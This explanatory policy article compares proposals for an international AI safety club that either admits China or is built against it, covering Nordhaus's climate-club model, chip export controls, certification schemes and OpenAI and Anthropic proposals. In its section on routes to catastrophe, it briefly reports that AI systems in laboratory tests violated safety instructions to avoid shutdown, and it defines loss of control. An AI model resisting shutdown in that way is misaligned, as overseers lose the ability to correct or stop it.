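# Admitting China to an international AI safety club or building one against it

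## What is an AI safety club?

An AI safety club is a group of states that agree on AI safety rules and share a benefit only with members that follow them. The benefit might be advanced computer chips, access to the best AI models, or entry to members' markets. The rules would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers have outlined such clubs for several years. As of December 2026, governments have founded many looser bodies for discussing AI, but no club of this kind.

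Much of the disagreement between the designs is about China. American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first report of a 40-member body the General Assembly set up in 2025. A club's founders would therefore have to decide whether to bring Chinese developers under its rules or try to hold them back.

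### Why clubs exist

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep people out. Oil runs down as people burn it, and its owner can refuse to sell it. One country's enjoyment of a stable climate takes nothing from another's, and nobody can shut a country out of it. A satellite network is a club good because many subscribers can use it at once, but the operator can cut off those who do not pay.

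In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues consider whether AI safety is a public good like a stable climate. A company that tests its models thoroughly pays the full cost, while people everywhere benefit from the lower risk. Each company and state therefore has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free-riding. As a result, too little total effort goes into safety.

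A club discourages free-riding by offering a benefit that countries get only if they do their share. Its members can withhold this benefit from outsiders, though they can't stop outsiders from gaining from a safer world. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives four conditions for a successful club: members have a resource they can share, each is better off even after counting its dues, they can exclude or penalise outsiders with little harm to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

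### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus starts from a world without a club, in which each country counts only the climate damage it suffers itself. In the simplest version of the model, a country sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from one ton of carbon dioxide. A country with a tenth of world output therefore sets a tenth of the price that would be best for the world. With real country sizes, average effort is about 12 percent of the efficient level. Voluntary treaties barely help. If all countries are identical, the only stable coalitions have two or three members, because the more a group does, the more each member gains by leaving and still benefiting from the others' efforts.

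The remedy is a uniform penalty tariff. Members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, say $25 per ton, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content. The tariff is meant to make countries join, and a duty on carbon content would cover too little trade to do that. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so such a duty would barely affect its coal plants.

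Nordhaus works through the United States' decision whether to join when the other high-income countries already have. The figures are net gains to the United States in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| Penalty tariff | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, a country that joins spends $11.9 billion on emission cuts to avoid $10.7 billion of climate damage. A country that stays out spends almost nothing and still avoids $7.3 billion of damage, nearly all of it through other countries' cuts. The tariff makes joining the better choice. An outsider loses $15.6 billion in trade, while a member gains $36.7 billion because it levies tariffs on the countries that remain outside. Members therefore profit from punishing outsiders and have no reason to stop. Nordhaus notes that many sanctions,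 by contrast, also hurt the country that imposes them.

The full model has 15 regions, and Nordhaus ran it under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, every region joined when the tariff was 2 percent or more. At $50, a 5 percent tariff secured over 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, most regions preferred paying the tariff to cutting emissions, and even a 10 percent tariff did not get all of them to join.

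Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, regions joined 68 percent of the time on average. The European Union joined in 83 percent of cases, the United States in 70, China in 63, India in 53 and South Africa in 45. China also preferred a less strict club. In one setting, its preferred carbon price was $14, compared with $28 for the United States.

Nordhaus offers this as an extended example, not a draft treaty, and his model assumes no retaliation. I would not rely on the exact percentages outside climate policy. But the relation between demands and penalties does carry over. A club can demand no more of its members than they would lose by staying out.

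### From carbon to chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes a fairly complete version of such a club for AI. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems with states that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting either promise. Their main tool would be export controls on AI chips and cloud computing. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) adds that members could refuse AI imports from countries without a safety certificate, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions not certified under the international aviation regime.

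In return, members could require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, which overlaps with the voluntary Seoul commitments of May 2024. They could also set rules for releasing models with such capabilities, require security against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitor the largest buyers of computing power. O'Keefe suggests that international inspectors and fellow members could both check compliance.

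Some of these benefits are easier to withhold than others. A chip is a physical object that its maker can decline to ship, and a model's owner can turn customers away. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) uses OpenAI's refusal to serve Chinese users to show that AI models are excludable. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does, nobody can take them back, and a club can hardly bargain with access to something that anyone can download.

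The analogy with climate is weakest for China. In Nordhaus's model, every country benefits when another cuts its emissions. But AI capability also brings military power, so giving chips to a new club member may make the existing members less safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the extreme case of artificial superintelligence and argues that if it gave its owner a decisive military advantage, rational states would see a rival's project as a threat requiring military intervention. Sharing chips with a rival remains a security problem under much milder assumptions.

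Excluding a country with a chip ban also costs more than doing so with a small tariff, because a tariff earns money for the country that imposes it, while a ban loses that country's chipmakers a customer. This makes it tempting to allow sales, as in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, subject to a 25 percent fee.

AI also has few leading players, at least in computing power. The United Nations panel puts 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers in the United States in 2025, 15 percent in China and 10 percent everywhere else. These shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and are rough. The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity in March 2025, and the research group Epoch AI has since retired it, though it considers the overall distribution broadly representative.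 The shares also show where the machines are located, not who rents them. The ranking is more reliable than the exact shares, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* still puts the two countries far ahead of everyone else.

Having only two big players ought to reduce free-riding. By Nordhaus's formula, ten equal countries acting alone would each make a tenth of the efficient effort, and two would each make half. But a club without China leaves out one of the two states whose conduct matters most, and makes it much harder to assume there will be no retaliation. Nordhaus also leaves out damage that becomes catastrophic past some threshold, and warns that it would raise a different set of problems. Such damage may be the central case for AI, since a single badly controlled system could do harm that care elsewhere would not offset.

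### Telling the two designs apart

A club that China could join differs from a club against it in its entry conditions and its aims. An inclusive club sets conditions on conduct, which China could meet, and uses penalties to change China's behaviour. An exclusive club bases membership on alliance or political system, and aims to limit what China can build.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a conduct test, making chip exports conditional on verifiable safety compliance. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies, which selects members by identity. As the Toda Peace Institute describes it, trusted partners would share chips and semiconductor technology and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation as a distant hope. The short-lived US "diffusion rule" for chip exports also sorted countries by identity, into three groups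 with close allies at the top (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Proposals do not always clearly pass both tests. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. A condition can also be worded as a rule about conduct but demand something no one-party state could grant, such as review of the AI regulator by independent courts. If the restrictions would stay in place even after China complied, the design is exclusive, whatever its charter says about safety.

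Existing groupings meet neither definition. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain initiative with 24 signatories, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. By their account, neither makes any benefit conditional on safe conduct.

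### One rule, two clubs

The same chip restriction can serve a club that admits China or one built against it. For example, a hypothetical rule could bar members from selling, or renting out through the cloud, more than 50,000 advanced AI chips a year to companies in any non-member state.

Whether China can join by meeting safety standards depends on the club's membership rule. One charter might admit any state whose developers submit frontier models to outside testing before release and let inspectors in. Another might admit only states that have a defence treaty with a founding member. Under either charter, Chinese companies would at first be limited to 50,000 chips in total. If China's developers opened their models to the testers a year later and satisfied the inspectors, China would join under the first charter and the cap would no longer apply to it. Under the second, the cap would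 remain, and Chinese companies may see little reason to have complied.

A cap that applied to no one would be a success for an inclusive club but a failure for an exclusive one. The inclusive club's cap would work like the tariff in Nordhaus's model, which nobody pays once every country has joined.

Governments could also shift from one version to the other. Officials who mainly want to slow China might vote for the testing clause and then find every Chinese test result unsatisfactory. If Beijing expected that, it would have little reason to start testing.

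### Three routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of very large-scale harm from AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways such harm could happen: loss of control, misuse, and war between great powers.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines loss of control as cases in which AI systems act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. Its likelihood is disputed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats it as the default outcome of superintelligence. The United Nations panel is more restrained, but it finds that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid shutdown.

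Misuse risks come from people who use AI to cause catastrophes or who are careless with it. The most common worry is biological weapons. The panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood. The evidence on hacking is firmer. In 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

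War is the route with the least direct evidence, so the case rests on strategic reasoning. The panel's mandate excludes military AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if states believed artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring a decisive strategic advantage, they would have an incentive to attack before an adversary obtained AGI.

A policy can lower the risk from one route while raising it from another. The Toda Peace Institute points out that an engineered pathogen or an uncontrolled system would not stop at a coalition's borders, so members have a stake in how carefully Chinese laboratories work. The risk of war depends more on what each government believes the other is about to do. Withholding chips from China might reduce the number of dangerous systems running there, but also give Beijing more reason to fear the ones running in America.

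## How would a club that admits China work?

The most detailed plan for a club that China could join is the certification scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). An International AI Organization would check whether each country regulates its AI companies properly, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put forward two looser ideas for a US-led body in 2026, one from its policy chief, Chris Lehane, in May and the other from its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, with a draft agreement under which the United States and China would jointly halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

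| | Certification scheme | Lehane's body | Altman's forum | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | A working licensing system for frontier AI | Left open | Taking part and following the rules | Limits on training, chips and research |
| Benefit | Trade in AI products, possibly chips | Shared safety standards | Access to the technology | Assurance that rivals have stopped too |
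| Penalty | Import bans, possibly chip bans | Left open | Loss of access, by implication | Chip controls, sanctions, then disruption |
| Who decides | A board with seats for leading AI states | The US leads | The US leads, with other governments and experts | A US-China council |
| China's place | Probable board member | Member | Unclear | Joint leader |

### Certifying countries

To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that meet the international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest that these laws require developers to get a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Before training began, developers would have to tell the regulator about their methods, data and hardware, and they or outside evaluators would assess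 the risks. Developers would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

Assessors would judge the results of a country's laws as well as the laws themselves. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, already does this by grading countries on 11 outcomes. A similar test would reveal if China had passed a licensing law but did not enforce it.

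Members would refuse any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. If China had no certificate, a member would turn away a Chinese car that ran on Chinese driving software and a Korean phone with a Chinese chatbot built in. Members could also stop selling chips and models to uncertified countries.

To keep governments from free-riding on each other's enforcement, Trager and colleagues suggest that countries write the trade bans into their own law as a condition of certification. The bans would then take effect unless governments acted together to stop them, and a government that wanted to spare China would have to change the international rules or risk its own certificate. But if one key market left, others could follow, and the arrangement might be reduced to a voluntary one or collapse.

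The board could reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries at the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites, reserves board seats for the ten states most advanced in atomic technology. China would almost certainly have a seat under such a rule. States without frontier developers would also have seats, as would technical experts and civil society.

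Trager and colleagues expect the United States and China to build capable regulators of their own, so foreign inspectors would not normally enter Chinese laboratories. Smaller countries could ask the international body to monitor companies for them. Domestic regulation protects trade secrets, which would make it easier for both powers to join, but it also means that much of the evidence about Chinese developers would come from the Chinese government.

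The scheme also leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. China or the United States could keep its certificate while its military trained a dangerous model. Trager and colleagues accept this gap because they expect military arms control to be slower and harder, and they think serious risks will appear first in the private sector.

China already applies the same principle in aviation. Its civil aviation law recognises foreign crew licences and airworthiness certificates only if the issuing country's requirements meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

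### How China could gain and lose a certificate

Suppose the United States, the European Union and Japan set up the organisation and China applies a year later. China passes a licensing law, and the assessors visit. They find that the law is adequate but that the regulator has never checked whether a developer used the hardware it declared. China hires more technical staff and starts checking, and the organisation certifies it. Products with Chinese AI can now enter every member's market. In return, China has to ban AI products from countries that lack a certificate.

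Two years later, the assessors learn that a Chinese data centre has rented 20,000 chips to an unlicensed developer. If the regulator fines the data centre and withdraws its licence, the system has worked as intended and China can keep its certificate. The certificate is in danger only if the regulator knew about the breach and did nothing, because the organisation certifies the government's oversight rather than each company's conduct.

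Even then, China would probably get a warning and an offer of help first. After an ICAO audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. The Financial Action Task Force puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Individual members might act sooner. In 2015, for example, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner flying from there to Russia crashed.

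If China still did nothing, it would lose its certificate and the import bans would take effect. Chinese exporters would lose customers, and foreign companies that had built products on Chinese models would have to replace those models. China could regain its certificate by fixing its oversight.

A threat like this is more credible against Kyrgyzstan than against China. Members would lose a major supplier without earning any tariff revenue, and China could retaliate. If one large market refused to take part, others would have a reason to refuse too. Trager and colleagues also concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers can stop a car, but they may never learn that a local company has downloaded a Chinese model and built it into an app.

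China's reward for joining is also uncertain. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues write that a certificate would probably be necessary for buying AI chips but not sufficient, since other considerations shape today's export restrictions. A certified China might therefore gain access to members' markets for AI products but still be unable to buy their best chips, and computing power may be the benefit Beijing wants most.

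### OpenAI's US-led body

OpenAI's public position on China has changed. In June 2023 Altman told a conference in Beijing that China should play a key role in shaping AI safeguards (The Star, *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines*, 2023). A year later he called for a US-led coalition to keep authoritarian states from taking the lead in AI, and Fortune (2024) listed export controls among his proposals.

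Lehane returned to the earlier position on 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he told reporters that the United States could use its lead in AI to build a global governance body that might include China. His model was the IAEA, which China belongs to. He suggested that one way to start would be to link the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing office, with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating.

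This settles China's place, but Lehane named no test that China would have to pass and no penalty for breaking the rules. The IAEA is an awkward model for either. When it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States both have vetoes. It also depends on the nuclear powers' shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers' interests in AI diverge more, though they all want to prevent a global catastrophe and keep small groups from gaining the means to threaten them.

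Altman's proposal, which appeared in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, describes the benefit more clearly. The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent technical experts would sit on it, and Altman hoped it would limit the commercial pressure on laboratories to race.

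Access to American models would be a real change for China, since OpenAI currently refuses to serve Chinese users. Members could also withdraw this benefit quickly.

### Would Altman's forum admit China?

Under Altman's membership rule, a country qualifies for the forum by taking part and following the rules. The rule neither names nor excludes China, so as worded, the forum would be open to China if it complied. Altman also cited the IAEA and the international aviation and financial rules as models, and China participates in all three. He wrote that everyone on Earth should benefit from AI.

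OpenAI's other statements about the proposal suggest a club of democracies instead. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman raised the idea at a lunch with G7 leaders and their guests two weeks before the op-ed, and that Lehane afterwards described it to reporters as a forum for "different democratic countries" to work on standards. Lehane said this work might in turn secure those countries' continued access to frontier models. The Trump administration had just cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, which helps to explain the interest in access.

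Two weeks after the op-ed, OpenAI restated the plan in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), which quoted Altman's sentence in full and presented it as part of a US-led framework with a "democratic vision for AI". The post discusses giving powerful tools to allies and trusted partners but does not mention China. Likewise, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* calls for cooperation among safety institutes so that "democracies and like-minded nations" can share evaluations.

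Some of the democratic language is about who governs the laboratories and has no bearing on which countries may join the club. In a passage of the op-ed that Reece (2026) reproduces, Altman argues that citizens and their elected representatives should make the rules instead of a few companies in San Francisco.

The primary texts therefore don't settle whether the club would admit China. Altman's rule would admit China if it complied, but OpenAI has not said that his forum would, and Lehane's description at the G7 suggests a club of democracies. We can't assume that the July proposal includes the May offer.

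OpenAI's later statements did not settle the matter. In September, Lehane (2026) called for compatible international standards, including on when development should slow or stop, but *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* did not propose a rule for membership. Later that month, the company asked Washington to lead work on global technical standards that would also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raises the question of whether Beijing would trust the United States to define the rules.

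### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The superintelligence agreement avoids that difficulty by giving the two countries equal standing. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that any halt depends on these two countries and must therefore accommodate the interests of both.

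The same limits on training would apply to everyone:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement would prohibit new training runs.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and would train under monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they could train freely.

Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under the proposed limits, neither company could repeat such a run. People could keep using existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be explicitly exempt. The upper limit is the same figure that Trager and colleagues gave as an example in 2023, but they used it as the point at which a developer would need a licence.

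The club would enforce its rules mainly by controlling AI chips. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones and ban clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the outright ban, but only a week to reach 10^22, the threshold for needing approval. The cap would therefore make it hard to break the ban with a small hidden cluster, but it would do much less to stop secret runs of the size that needs approval.

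The agreement would also restrict research, a step Scher and colleagues call regrettable but necessary. They cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year, so a limit on computation alone would gradually lose its effect. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval.

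China and the United States would each be assured that the other had stopped, but the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the lead could not provide much safety anyway. In late 2025, they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, a developer in a third country might reach the same point in a couple of years.

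Other states that joined could gain security guarantees and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. As a member, China would help run these controls, which are similar to those the United States now applies to it. If states outside the club worked towards superintelligence, they could also face sanctions and eventually action to disrupt their projects.

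It is less clear what would happen if one of the two leaders cheated. Neither could easily discipline the other through a council they run together, and sanctions between them would be costly. The other side's strongest penalty would be to resume training, which would end the agreement. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the halt.

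They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the more demanding limits as concern grows.

### Partial admission

A club could also let China join some of its work without giving it a vote or every benefit. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests such an arrangement for that network, a group of government testing bodies that does not include China. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associates could join working groups and use selected material, but could not vote. Observers would contribute expertise to particular projects.

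Associate status is meant mainly for countries whose safety work is just beginning. But Adan and colleagues also recommend it for a country that does substantial safety work but that core members hesitate to trust. They suggest admitting specific Chinese participants as associates or observers, such as prominent scientists, university centres and organisations that do technical safety research. Members would then have a channel to Chinese experts without having to admit the Chinese government, but the club would leave out the people who can order a Chinese developer to stop.

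Companies could join as well as nations, and Altman's formula covers both. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the three companies were considering a self-regulatory body to set safety standards. If such a body admitted foreign developers, a company like DeepSeek could in principle submit to the same tests in return for recognition abroad, even without an agreement between Beijing and Washington.

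The Forest Stewardship Council certifies timber companies in this way, and buyers pay more for the certified wood. But a Chinese developer that had promised foreign testers access to its models would have to break that promise if its government forbade it, so the certification scheme has good reason to deal with governments. Adan and colleagues worry instead that companies might capture the body that is supposed to check them, so they would admit companies only as observers.

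Narrow working groups require the least trust. Adan and colleagues list several things safety institutes could share at very low risk, including their testing software, their views on which models to test, and their definitions of an AI incident. They would keep the methods for testing national security risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks, among countries that already share intelligence. A group set up for one project and a fixed period would let members try working with a Chinese institute and stop if it went badly.

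On the weekend of 19 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a similar arrangement, in which their countries would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI then proposed shared ways to classify and respond to incidents, both in testing and in the real world. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) also mentions a possible hotline. Neither country would have to give up chips or slow its research to join such an arrangement, so joining would give each government little leverage over the other's laboratories.

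### Could China take the benefits and evade the duties?

The main objection to admitting China is that it would collect chips and models, build up its industry and break the rules in secret. How much it could gain depends on how fast the benefits arrive and how long the cheating goes unnoticed. If members sold China 200,000 advanced chips a year and needed 18 months to discover a violation and stop deliveries, China would keep 300,000 chips. If sales began at 20,000 a year and rose only after clean audits, China would keep 30,000 by cheating early.

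Staging the benefits therefore limits the loss, and each of the more detailed proposals allows it. Under the certification scheme, members could open their markets first and hold back chips, because a certificate does not guarantee chip sales. Associates of a safety network would see only selected material. The superintelligence agreement would begin with transparency, before either side gave up anything it could not recover.

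The club could sensibly start by offering China the benefits that are easiest to withdraw. Market access is easy to withdraw, because a government can close its market again with an order to customs. Chips are much harder, because a government cannot recall them from a Chinese data centre. Access to models falls in between, because a company can cut off a user, but the user may already have trained a rival system on the model's answers. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of doing this at a fraction of the original cost and with fewer safeguards.

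The other answer is to suspend China if it breaks the rules. Under the certification scheme, the trade bans would already be in members' laws, so governments would not have to build a new coalition for each violation. This works only if they can detect violations, and a dishonest Chinese regulator could hide a lot. Trager and colleagues suggest that leading states might run their own checks abroad, as American aviation officials do. They warn that checks on individual companies would be controversial and could make the international certificate less valuable. Inspections also carry a risk for honest countries, because rivals might use them to learn AI secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

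Scher and colleagues rely less on either government's word. Both governments would use their own intelligence services to look for hidden chips and projects, alongside inspectors, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. China could also take fewer benefits with it if it left, because its main benefit would be American restraint, which the United States could end at any time. The danger is that a secret Chinese project might make decisive progress before anyone noticed, and Beijing would fear the same of an American one.

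Staging also gives members who mainly want to slow China an easy way to stall, since they can always ask for another audit. A seat on the board would let China argue against such delays but would not require any American company to sell chips to China.

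## How would a club against China work, and has denial slowed China?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has made the fullest public case for an exclusive club. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), its chief executive, Amodei, urged democracies to share AI chips and safety rules with one another and to deny chips to their adversaries. A month earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated that quick action could give the United States and its allies a 12-to-24-month lead in the most capable models.

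A club against China can work only if denial gives its members a lead and that lead makes AI safer. Four years of American chip controls give some evidence about what denial can do.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, perhaps within a year or two. He writes that a nation three years behind its rival could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He also fears that governments could use AI to make repression permanent, so he wants the most powerful states to be democracies.

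Besides controlling the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, coalition members would adopt compatible safety rules. Amodei wants other members to match his plan for the United States, which requires independent testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. Members would also pool their defences against hostile AI and help each other's economies adopt AI.

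China could join in principle. The coalition would start with democracies, and Amodei would then admit less natural partners willing to meet its standards. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties, and Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as already using AI for censorship and mass surveillance in Xinjiang. To qualify, the party would have to give up some of its main tools of control. Until it did, the coalition would try to limit what China could build.

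The idea also has support outside the industry. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

### How a lead is supposed to help

Anthropic argues that developers with more chips can run more experiments, find better training methods and use more AI systems to help design the next model, so an advantage in compute should grow into an advantage in models. It thinks Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones because they smuggle chips, rent them abroad and copy American models. If Washington stopped all this, Anthropic thinks, Chinese developers would not reach the capabilities American companies had in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

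Developers could use the extra time for testing and repairs. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January 2028 that can break into most hospital computer systems, and Chinese developers are 18 months behind. The company could test the model for four months, spend the next six sharing it only with people who repair hospital software, and release it with safeguards in November. A comparable Chinese model would appear in July 2029. If the lead were only six months, it would appear in July 2028, two months after the repairs began.

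In April 2026, Anthropic similarly gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. That month, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025.

A longer lead could also make it easier for companies and governments to be cautious. If Chinese competitors were close behind, companies would be tempted to cut tests short, and governments might avoid regulating for fear of losing the race.

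The last step is diplomacy. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese AI experts now, but thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead. This might work by the logic of Nordhaus's climate club, since China would lose more by staying out if the American lead were larger.

### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

A lead over China does not oblige American companies to slow down. A company 18 months ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of another American company, so it would still have a reason to hurry. The argument therefore works only if rules bind every American developer. Amodei proposes such rules, but a government could easily adopt his chip controls without them.

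Slowing down would also use up some of the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could spare it, because its main advantage is having about nine times China's compute. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory works only about 1.9 times as fast. If so, it could match the Chinese laboratory's pace with less than 30 percent of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

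The calculation assumes that both sides start with equally capable AI and that export controls keep working. Security matters at least as much. Parrack warns that China could wipe out much of the lead overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets, and that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state.

The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that if the United States slows down, it must make a serious effort to ensure that China shows similar restraint. A strategy of excluding China would then still need an agreement with China.

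The bargaining step is the least developed part of Anthropic's case. The company does not say how large a lead the United States should have before it starts to bargain, or what it should offer. If it offered chips, it would be trading away the source of its lead. It might also see little need for a deal once it was far ahead. And a coalition meant to keep China behind would find it hard to promise that it would lift the restrictions if China complied.

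### Anthropic's interest and the Toda Peace Institute's objection

Anthropic would gain commercially from much of what it recommends. Chip controls hold back Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, and action against copying protects Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also asks the government to promote exports of American AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing the month the essay came out. Amodei does also ask for binding rules on his own company. Anthropic's commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for outside measurements of how well the controls work.

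Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, objects that a closed coalition would struggle with verification because its members could not see inside laboratories in the states they had excluded. It would also struggle for legitimacy because those states, along with many poorer countries exposed to cyberattacks and engineered diseases, would have no part in writing the rules. Ryan points out that governments designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections for rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, and he wants a body broader than any one coalition to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

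Ryan himself raises the counter-argument that a coalition that waits for a universal system might wait forever. Countries spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan answers that hard verification problems are a reason to start early.

Amodei's better reply is that the most capable models come from American companies, so rules that bind those companies would cover the most dangerous systems without Beijing's consent, and the coalition could add members later. But this argument works only while the American lead lasts. If Chinese developers are six months behind, they will have an equally dangerous model, outside the coalition's rules, six months after each American advance. A two-year lead would give the coalition much longer to prepare.

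### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. Three Chinese companies ordered more than 1.3 million of them, worth over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours stricter controls.

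Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Later that year Washington let Nvidia resume sales to China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called this necessary to get China to restart shipments of essential materials, which it had stopped in retaliation.

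Since President Trump's announcement in December 2025, the best chip China may buy under licence has been Nvidia's H200. Its processing performance is almost ten times the export-control threshold, according to the Institute for Progress. Trump had earlier refused to let China buy the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

For most of this period, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The export rules covered shipments of hardware, so a company in Hangzhou could train a model over the internet on restricted chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop this, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

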